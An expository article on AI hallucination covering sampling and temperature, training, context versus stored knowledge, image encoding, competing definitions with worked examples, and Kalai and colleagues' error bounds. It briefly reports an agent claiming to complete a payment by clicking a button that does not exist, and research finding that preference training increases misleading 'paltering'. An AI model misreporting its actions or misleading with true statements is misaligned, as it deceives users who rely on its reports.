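# Hallucination in language and vision models: what counts as one, and what context, ensembles and images do to reduce it

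## How language and vision models produce their answers

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement by a generative model that departs from what it should match, such as the facts, a document the user supplied, an image or the state of a computer program. For example, a chatbot might cite a court case that never took place, or a captioning system might mention a dog in a photograph of an empty street. Models produce these errors by the same procedure as correct answers, and the errors read just as smoothly.

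The word "hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind, and psychiatrists such as Jean-Étienne Esquirol later narrowed it to perception without an external stimulus (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Loki's Dance of Illusions*). In an early technical use for text, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used it for any span of a summary that the input document did not support. One system they tested summarized an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and called the rival candidate, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". The article mentioned both Khan and the mayor but did not connect them.

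When models began to answer questions without a source document, "hallucination" came to mean any fluent but false statement. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces that change and a similar one in work on images, where the word first meant objects or attributes that did not match the picture. Some computer scientists, including Mary Shaw, dislike the term because it credits software with a mind, but it remains in use.

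### From tokens to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. K2-Horizon, a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 250,624 of them in all but its smallest member, according to the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence of $n$ tokens, written $w_1$ to $w_n$, is the product of the steps:

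$$P(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

No step in this loop looks anything up or compares the sentence with the world, unless someone builds such a step around the model.

Picking a token at random in proportion to its probability is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model's raw output is a score $z_i$ for each token, and the software turns scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature $\tau$:

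$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software just picks that token.

Suppose a user asks about the first mayor of Eastholm, an invented town, and the model has written "The first mayor of Eastholm was a". The mayor was in fact a lawyer. With invented numbers, and only four candidate tokens, the next step might look like this:

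| Next token | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer (true) | 100% | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| merchant (false) | 0% | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| doctor (false) | 0% | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| farmer (false) | 0% | 1% | 5% | 12% |

At temperature 1, half of all runs produce a false sentence, and in nearly one run in three the model describes the mayor as a merchant. That sentence is as grammatical as the true one. The model then generates the next words from text that includes "merchant", so it may well add a warehouse and a shipping fortune.

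Temperature 0 cures this only when the most probable answer is correct. If the probabilities were the same but the mayor really was a merchant, temperature 1 would give a wrong answer 70% of the time and temperature 0 would give one every time. *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a 2026 paper on industrial uses of language models, explains that a low temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot supply an association that the model lacks or correct one that it has learned wrongly.

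The measured effect of temperature depends on which questions are tested. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) tested each model on questions it had already answered correctly, asking each one ten times at rising temperatures. Accuracy fell for every model, and small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. Because the test started from correct answers, it could only record losses and left out cases where the top token is false and a random draw might land on the truth. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) ran four recent open models on all of its 1,094 questions, and the share with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point between temperature 0 and temperature 1.

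Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 models questions about supplied documents. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. In 53% of the combinations, however, a higher temperature produced fewer fabrications, meaning invented answers to questions the documents could not answer. With the shortest documents, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about two percentage points, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models. For a system that hallucinates, changing the model is therefore probably worth considering well before adjusting the temperature.

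### How training sets the probabilities

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model computes probabilities for each next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The adjustments depend only on which token came next, so a false sentence that appears often in the corpus becomes more probable by the same mechanism as a true one.

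Many developers now extend this stage by training the model to predict more carefully chosen data, such as long documents and records of software tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) calls this midtraining and reports that frontier models now include it. Midtraining added about 1.9 trillion tokens to the training of the largest K2-Horizon model.

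Pretraining produces what *Controllable AI* (2026) calls a base model, which is fluent and broadly knowledgeable but has no particular task. When given a question, it may continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. The second stage, post-training, trains the model to answer questions. Part of this stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of good responses. *Controllable AI* argues that such fine-tuning mostly draws out and formats abilities the base model already has.

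The other part is reinforcement learning. Here the model writes its own answers $x$, a scoring rule $R$ gives each one a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

The reward may represent human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Post-training can also target hallucination directly. The K2 Team trained one of its specialist versions on instruction following and abstention (declining to answer). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) found that training on examples of hedging, refusing and attributing statements to the context improved factuality scores without lowering other scores. But the reward depends only on the text, and nobody checks the model's internal states in this phase, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026)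 points out, so a lucky guess can receive the same score as a well-founded answer.

### Stored knowledge and context

A trained model answers using information stored in its weights during training and information in its context. The context is everything the model receives when it answers, including instructions, documents, search results and earlier turns of the conversation.

A model's weights are much smaller than the text it was trained on. The files for the biggest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, and it was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. That is about a twentieth of a byte per token, far too little to store a copy of the corpus. A model will probably retain facts that the corpus repeats in many places, but probably not a rarely mentioned one, such as the name of a town's first mayor. Stored knowledge also has a cutoff date. Gemma 4's pretraining data ends in January 2025,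 so its pretrained weights can't contain anything that happened between then and July 2026, when its technical report appeared.

Unlike a model's weights, context lasts only as long as the exchange, and an operator can change it in seconds without any training. The space for context has grown a good deal. The largest K2-Horizon model began pretraining on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and ended midtraining with room for 512,000. If the operator pastes in a page of Eastholm's history that gives the mayor's profession, the probability of the right token should rise close to 100%, even though the weights have not changed.

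Language models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training, and their weights can themselves hold conflicting versions of a fact, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026). In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept the wording of a claim in the context the same and changed only its stated authority. This shifted how often models followed the claim over their stored knowledge. To find the mechanism, they swapped certain internal values between matched high-authority and low-authority prompts. The swap reproduced 30–68% of the shift across three families of models, while control swaps reproduced almost none of it.

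So a sentence vouching for a source can change the model's answer, whether or not the source is reliable. Models also don't seem to have one general mechanism for switching between memory and context. When Shih and colleagues used a direction in the model's internal values learned from a different task, it closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for a direction learned from the task being tested. Test designers have also begun to separate the sources models draw on. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores models separately on stored knowledge, web search, supplied documents and images.

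Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer. Gemma 4 has this as an optional mode, and its developers credit it with better results in mathematics and coding. The model generates the trace token by token, just as it generates the answer. The trace, including any mistakes in it, then becomes part of the context for the answer.

### How an image enters the model

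A vision-language model adds a front end that turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers in the same format the language model uses internally for text tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder cuts the image into square patches and flattens each patch into a list of pixel values. It multiplies each list by a matrix to produce a vector, then adds a marker of the patch's position. Several layers of processing then let each patch's vector take in information from the others, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can include some information about the dog around it. A final projection converts the vectors to the language model's format, and the model receives these visual tokens alongside the text.

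The writing works as before. Every step in the formula gains one more condition, the visual tokens $V$:

$$P(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n \mid V) = P(w_1 \mid V) \times P(w_2 \mid V, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid V, w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

A model therefore still writes a sentence about a photograph by choosing one token at a time. The picture influences the probabilities, as do the captions and articles the model was trained on, but the equation does not fix how much influence the picture must have.

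Vision-language models compress images heavily on input. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them into 256 visual tokens. Gemma 4 caps the number of visual tokens at one of five settings between 70 and 1,120. Its 12-billion-parameter version has no separate encoder and sends each patch of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication. Apertus 1.5 instead converts the image into discrete codes that are in the same vocabulary as the words, with 1,024 codes for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, according to its 2026 technical report.

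Detail can be lost when the encoder turns an image into tokens. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) studied the encoder of Qwen3.8, which produces one visual token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. In one test photograph, the four white stripes on a shoe spanned only two tokens, and the model counted three stripes. When the researchers enlarged the photograph fourfold, the stripes spanned eight tokens and the model counted four. Striped sports shoes commonly have three stripes, so a learned expectation may have filled in the detail missing from the two tokens.

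A second experiment from the AllSpark Team shows that a language model can give a wrong answer even when the visual tokens contain the right information. The researchers placed between 6 and 20 simple shapes in a strip that the encoder turned into ten visual tokens. A simple classifier recovered the right count from those tokens every time. Given the same tokens, the language model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, and never when there were more. Those results come from a single encoder, but they suggest that a false description of an image may result either from information missing from the visual tokens or from how the language model uses them.

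### Three ways to change the answer

Most remedies for hallucination change some part of this process. The first gives the model more context, for instance by searching for documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. This can supply a missing fact if the search finds the right page and the model bases its answer on it.

The second combines several answers, from one model or from many. In the Eastholm example, a vote over many samples would usually pick "lawyer", because that token has a probability of 50% and the next most likely token has 30%. If the mayor had been a merchant, the vote would still have picked "lawyer", which would have been wrong.

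The third adds other kinds of input, mainly images, so that an answer can use evidence that is not in the text, but the model can also misdescribe that input.

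## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

In the Eastholm example, we knew the mayor was a lawyer, so "merchant" was false. People who run real systems seldom know the answer in advance. A model may contradict a document that is itself wrong, or add a true detail that its source lacks. Whether either is a hallucination depends on what the output should match, and whoever judges the output has to decide that first.

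### The reference-world definition

Liu and colleagues posted a definition of hallucination in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. It starts with a reference world, $W$, which determines what is true. Formally, $W$ consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules about which states and histories can go together. In practice, it might be a source document, a database, a web page or a running program. In chess, it would be the position on the board, the moves that led there and the rules of the game.

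The view, $V$, is the part of the reference world that the model can see. A chess model might receive a description of the board, or only the list of moves. The conflict rule, $P$, settles which source wins when two disagree. The judge then splits the output $y$ into its separate claims, written $C(y)$, and a truth function $T$ gives each claim $c$ one of three values: true, false or unknown. With $x$ standing for the input, an output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false:

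$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false for some } c \in C(y)$$

In one chess position from the paper, the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move is false because a pawn stands in the way.

Under this definition, a false answer counts as a hallucination even if the model wasn't given the information needed to get it right. In another example, a model with no documents to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. This is a hallucination because the winner was Jon Fosse. What the model was given does matter for repairing the error. A search might help if the Nobel announcement was missing from the context, but more searching probably won't help if the announcement was there and the model didn't use it.

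Counting an answer as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim is a strict standard, and it gets stricter as answers get longer. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing a false one, and an answer with 50 claims has about a 64% chance ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). So the share of answers counted as hallucinations can be far higher than the share of claims that are false.

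The share of false claims also depends on how the judge divides the text. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, collected human judgments of 20,000 answers about images. One question, in French, was what a black sheep in a photograph was doing, and the model answered that it was grazing. All three annotators marked invented content in the answer, but one marked four separate stretches of text, another marked two, and the third marked the whole answer as a single error.

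### Sherlock Holmes, an earnings report and a missing button

Liu and colleagues open with a puzzle. A passage in the context reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. That answer makes two claims, and their status depends on the conflict rule:

| Claim | If the document wins | If the real world wins |
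|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | unknown | true |
| Holmes has no real address | false | true |
| Verdict on the answer | hallucination | no hallucination |

Someone who tests summaries would probably check answers against the document, while someone who tests general knowledge would probably check them against the real world. The choice also determines whether the obvious answer, "221B Baker Street", counts as true. It is true according to the document, but a literal-minded judge who used the real world as the reference would have to mark it false. That would be a silly result for a reader of detective stories, so the operator of a literature tutor should make the stories the reference.

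The second example is an invented news article about a company called TechCorp. Its quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia. In a model's summary, TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised its strong performance. The article is the reference, and nothing outside it may override it. Although the revenue figure is correct, the false claim about beating expectations is enough by itself to count as a hallucination.

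The praise is less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues mark it false because it clashes with Smith's explanation of a shortfall, but an executive can explain a shortfall and praise the company on the same call. The label depends on another of their stipulations, that the article is a complete account of the events. If it is complete, praise it doesn't mention never happened. Without that stipulation, the claim should be labeled unknown. The stipulation is easy to overlook when writing a standard, but it determines how to label every unsupported detail a model adds.

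The article also reported that TechCorp's shares fell 8%, but the summary left this out. The omission could matter to an investor, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition because an omission is not a claim.

Agents, models that take actions such as clicking and typing, need a further step because their actions imply claims. In the third example, a user tells a web agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and writes that it is completing the payment. The reference is the page's code, and the conflict rule puts the page above the user's instruction. Clicking a button implies that it exists, and this one does not, so the agent has hallucinated. The user also assumed that the button existed, so the conflict rule has to cover instructions as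 well as documents.

If the agent had described both buttons correctly and then pressed "Cancel", Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error, because they reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world. They also exclude cases where a model may be uncertain inside but has learned to sound sure. Their formula doesn't exclude these cases, though. It depends only on what the model claims, so a confident guess that turns out false counts as a hallucination even if the model was uncertain. For a working system the formula is the better guide, since the people judging outputs can't see a model's beliefs.

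Liu and colleagues argue that a shared definition of hallucination helps predict where a fix will carry over, even though summaries, question answering and agents each have their own tests and fixes. Retrieval, for example, helps a lot when the reference is a collection of documents but little when it is the state of a running program.

### Accepted norms as a standard

A looser definition is that a hallucination is any output outside accepted norms, meaning what informed people regard as correct or reasonable. Li and colleagues give perhaps the closest formal version. For each question $q$, they define a set $F(q)$ of responses "considered correct or acceptable", and any response outside the set is a hallucination. The formula does not specify who decides which responses belong in the set. For factual questions, they also require agreement with objectively true statements, which avoids some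 of the problems discussed below.

Suppose that in early 2026 someone asked a model for the exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, which is roughly the smallest power for which a computer can multiply two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers in about $n^\omega$ steps. The method taught in school takes about $n^3$. Alman and Li (2026) gave the best proven limits as 2 from below and 2.371339 from above, and noted that people frequently conjecture that the answer is 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with that statement formalized in the proof checker Lean, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the model had answered 9/4, a judge who went by expert expectation would have marked a true answer as a hallucination.

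A judge who used the proven limits as the reference would have done better. 9/4 lies between those limits, so in early 2026 the judge would have answered "unknown". Since November the answer would be "true".

With no proof to draw on, the model would have reached 9/4 only by a lucky guess. Li and colleagues count such cases as "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model reached it by faulty reasoning or without support in its training data. An operator can rarely tell this from the answer alone.

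Judging output by accepted norms also misses errors that many people share. For example, many readers would accept a model's claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains. A defender could fairly reply that the relevant norms are those of experts, and that mathematicians accept a result only once somebody has proved it. But that makes proof the standard, rather than acceptance.

The idea is partly right, because every verdict depends on a standard that somebody chose. Liu and colleagues concede that no complete reference world exists for open-ended questions. They recommend a bounded, versioned source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. A judge then tests whether the output agrees with that source, which is not quite the same as testing whether it is true. If a clinic's guidelines are out of date, its assistant can match them and still give bad advice.

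### Unfaithful, ungrounded or overconfident

Researchers who study summaries and translations judge them against the source document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives an intrinsic example in which a summary says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. If a summary of the TechCorp article added that Jane Smith grew up in Ohio, that would be an extrinsic hallucination even if it were true.

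True statements can be intrinsic hallucinations too. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context lists Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998. The model's answer is correct, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the context. That classification makes sense if the job is to report what a document contains, but not if the user wants to know when Google was founded.

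Mickus and colleagues apply the same approach to images. Their annotators marked a factual claim as a hallucination if they could not confirm it from the picture, but did not mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". They sorted the errors into inventions, mischaracterizations, misread text, miscounts and a small group of other errors.

The word "extrinsic" has since acquired other meanings. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the context neither supports nor refutes. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for content that no supplied input or known reference supports. Published rates of extrinsic hallucination may therefore measure different things.

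Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factuality. On their account, judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which people may dispute, while judging hallucination requires only a comparison with what the model had access to. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked after the Paris games which city last hosted the Summer Olympics. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is false but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If it answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. If a supplied document places the 2024 games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

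This scheme is useful to developers because different errors need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents it from making things up but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying documents can bring old knowledge up to date. The scheme is less useful to users, who are misled by an error whatever its source. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so they exclude outdated facts and popular misconceptions.

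It is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues write their questions from Wikipedia articles and assume that most leading models trained on them. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HALLUHARD* that a model may have learned a claim elsewhere, so a claim that contradicts Wikipedia may still match the training data. Their test requires the model to cite its sources and checks whether the sources exist and support the claims.

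Fan and colleagues describe their definition as aligned with that of Bang and colleagues, but the difference in wording matters. They count an output as a hallucination if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its context support it. Read literally, this means "Paris" in the Mars example is not a hallucination, since stored knowledge supports it. They also exclude bad search results, biases in the training data and faulty reasoning, so they consider 1 + 1 = 3 a reasoning error rather than a hallucination.

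Other researchers see hallucination as a calibration problem, in which a model answers despite being unsure, often because its training rewarded guessing. Liu and colleagues reply with the example of the payment form. A well-calibrated agent that doesn't know which buttons exist would admit to being unsure and make no false claim, but the payment would still not go through. Better calibration can therefore remove hallucinations without making the system more useful.

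In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning a wrong answer that contains no explicit expression of uncertainty. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% used a definition of this kind. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work.

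Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors by whether rephrasing the question can produce the right answer. A tester tries about ten versions without adding hints. If any version works, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If no version works, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably needs new information. The distinction is useful because the remedies Kim and colleagues tested worked far better on semantic illusions.

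However, their labels fit questions better than individual answers. Suppose a model confidently gives a user a false answer, answers none of the rephrased versions correctly, and admits uncertainty on one of them. The formal rules classify the question as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination, even though the user received a confident falsehood. If the model instead tells the user "I don't know" but gets one rephrased version right, the rules label the question a "semantic illusion", a type of hallucination, even though the model told the user nothing false. The labels are adequate for choosing a remedy, but reviewing complaints about particular answers requires a different rule.

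### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

Many objections concern the word itself. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 publications and a survey of 171 practitioners, which found that the word's meaning had drifted and that researchers' definitions didn't match users' experience. "Confabulation" is a popular replacement. In medicine it refers to false stories that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. Kim and colleagues think it fits only errors due to missing or inaccessible knowledge, so they keep "hallucination" as the general term. They cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

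One proposed term is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Several writers have applied his definition to language models. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human preferences rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures truth. This account of current training is too sweeping, because developers also reward answers that pass automatic checks.

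*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of indifference to truth and finds that training on human feedback is associated with more indifference, including more "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. Definitions of hallucination based on false claims miss paltering. For example, a summary that gave TechCorp's revenue as $2.1 billion but left out the missed forecast could badly mislead an investor without containing a false claim.

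"Bullshit" is of little use, though, as a test for single outputs. If a model is indifferent to truth, all its statements qualify, whether they are true, false, hedged or unverifiable. Frankfurt's definition also concerns assertions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion does, so the term in its exact sense doesn't apply to apologies. It presumably doesn't apply to a short story that a user has requested either. Liu and colleagues think replacing "hallucination" is unrealistic because the word is too well established, and they are probably right.

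The definitions differ most on the cases reviewers find hardest. Few of the papers discuss every case, so some entries in this table are inferred from the wording of the definition.

| Definition | Unverifiable claim | Hedged claim | Fiction | Planning or arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False against a reference world (Liu and colleagues) | Unknown, so it passes unless the reference is complete | "Likely" is out of scope; "70% likely" is a claim to judge | Depends on whether the reference is the story or the real world | Planning errors pass; a false sum counts if the reference includes arithmetic |
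| Unfaithful to the source | Counts as extrinsic, even if true | No general rule; passes for Mickus and colleagues | Passes if it matches the source | A sum counts if the source contradicts or lacks it |
| Ungrounded in training data and context (Fan and colleagues) | Counts if neither supports it | No stated rule | Passes if a known or supplied story supports it | Reasoning errors pass |
| Confident error (Kim and colleagues) | No verdict without a known right answer | Passes | Depends on the answer key | A confident wrong sum counts |
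| Outside the acceptable set (Li and colleagues) | Depends on who sets the limits | Depends on who sets the limits | Depends on who sets the limits | Logical errors count |

For most working systems, the reference-world definition is the best starting point because it requires users to state choices that the other definitions leave implicit. It handles hedged claims poorly, so an operator who adopts it needs a separate rule for them. One outcome can hardly refute a forecast of 70%, and if a model put "likely" in front of every falsehood, none would count as a hallucination.

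### When a generated picture is wrong

OpenAI's video generator Sora produced a clip of a steam train on the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland. The clip shows two tracks with trains running on the right, although the real viaduct has only one track and British trains normally keep left. The locomotive has an extra chimney, the carriages differ in length, and one of them bends as it rounds the curve.

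A video contains no sentences, so a judge first has to work out what it is being used to claim. If a travel company captions the clip "The Glenfinnan Viaduct", it is presenting the clip as a real structure and the second track is false, but if a director uses the same footage in a fantasy film, the second track is part of the fictional setting. A judge can also check the video against the prompt. The extra track is an error if the prompt names the viaduct, but a prompt for "a steam train crossing a Highland bridge" doesn't specify the number of tracks.

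The other faults have to be judged against different references. A train running on the right is wrong in any realistic scene set in Britain, even on an invented bridge. The bent carriage conflicts with how solid objects behave, so it is an error in any realistic film but acceptable in a cartoon. Carriages of different lengths look odd, but a real railway could couple them together.

*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) traces the idea of AI hallucination to image generators that produced distorted or fabricated objects. But computer vision researchers were already using "face hallucination" for a technique that deliberately adds plausible detail to blurry photographs of faces. The added detail is harmless in a family album, but police who used the sharpened picture to identify a suspect would be treating invented detail as fact about someone's face.

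The standard is even stricter in medical imaging, where the image must match the patient's body. Doctors use models to remove noise from PET scans, which show activity inside the body. If a model adds a spot that isn't there, that is an error however realistic the spot looks. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) warns that what such a model learns may deviate from the ground truth, especially when it has little training data.

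Text about images needs its own rule for cases where no image was supplied. If the model confidently describes one anyway, some researchers call the result a mirage and count it separately.

### A checklist for writing down the standard

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after the airline's chatbot gave out a false rule. According to the chatbot, customers could request a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the date of the ticket. The actual policy did not allow requests after booking. An airline that wanted to check such a chatbot could start by writing down answers to these questions:

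1. What is the reference, and which version of it? For example, the fare rules in force on the day of the conversation.
2. Is the reference complete? If it is, any discount it doesn't list does not exist, and a claim that one does is false. If it isn't, the claim is unknown.
3. What could the model see? The airline should store the documents and messages behind each answer, so that reviewers can tell a missing page from an ignored one.
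4. Which source wins a conflict? The fare rules should probably outrank both the model's stored knowledge and a customer's own account of the rules.
5. What is a claim? The list should include claims that an action implies: a link to a refund form implies that the form exists. Reviewers also need to know whether to count false claims or answers that contain one.
6. What happens to unknown and hedged claims? "You can probably apply later" may deserve the same treatment as "you can apply later", because a customer could lose money by relying on either.
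7. Which errors belong under another heading? A wrong total, an omitted deadline and a transfer to the wrong department all need fixing, but the fixes differ from those for an invented rule.
8. Do two reviewers reach the same verdicts? They should label the same sample separately and rewrite any rule that they read differently. In a check by Fan and colleagues, two annotators who had to read academic papers to judge each claim still disagreed about 7.5% of the time on whether the cited source supported it.

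## Why a fluent answer can be false

Models' ability to write false answers fluently has a lot to do with what repeats in their training data. A model can learn the form of a birthday notice from every birthday notice it sees, but it can learn one person's birthday only from texts that mention that person.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday in the format DD-MM, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers followed the format but were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

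### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. They split a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements, $V$, and errors, $E$. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random.

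Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The grader counts the model as accepting a statement if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set, and as rejecting it otherwise. The result is a floor under the model's error rate when it writes:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

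- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the "is it valid" test that the model gets wrong.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

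The factor of 2 arises because all the errors share half of the test equally, so each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice the statement's share of the test.

Suppose instead that the model rejects some valid statements. These make up some share of the training text, and if $\delta$ is small, all the statements the model rejects make up about the same share of its output. The valid ones are few and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so they account for very little of that share, at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest is errors.

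Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can easily tell valid from invalid, and its minimum error rate on them is close to zero. It can't tell a correct birthday from a wrong one this way because birthdays follow no pattern.

### Birthdays in Eastholm

Suppose Eastholm has 1,000 residents, all equally likely to come up in a text. Ignoring leap years, there are 365,000 possible statements that give a resident's birthday as a particular date, of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. The training data includes the birthdays of 800 residents, and the model has memorized them all. For each of the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates.

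On the test, this model accepts the 800 statements it has memorized. It gives each statement about the other 200 residents a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so it rejects them all. This misclassifies only the 200 true ones, which are a fifth of the valid half and so a tenth of the test. The model gives 80% of its probability to the statements it accepts, and they make up 80% of the training distribution, so $\delta$ is zero. The floor is $2 \times 10\% - 0.27\% - 0$, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because it has a 20% chance of writing about an unfamiliar resident and then picks a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

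In a real corpus, nobody knows how many people are missing. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method of Alan Turing's: the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Their singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. If the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, then with at least 99% probability

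$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, or 364 for a birthday.

Say a corpus contains 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. The next two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with $\delta = 0$ has an error rate of at least 18.0%. With a million mentions and the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to 7.7%. With 10,000 mentions, the third term alone is 90%, which is more than the singleton rate, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

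Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The birthdays that appeared once only help to estimate how often those people come up, so the minimum would hold even if a model had memorized every one of them.

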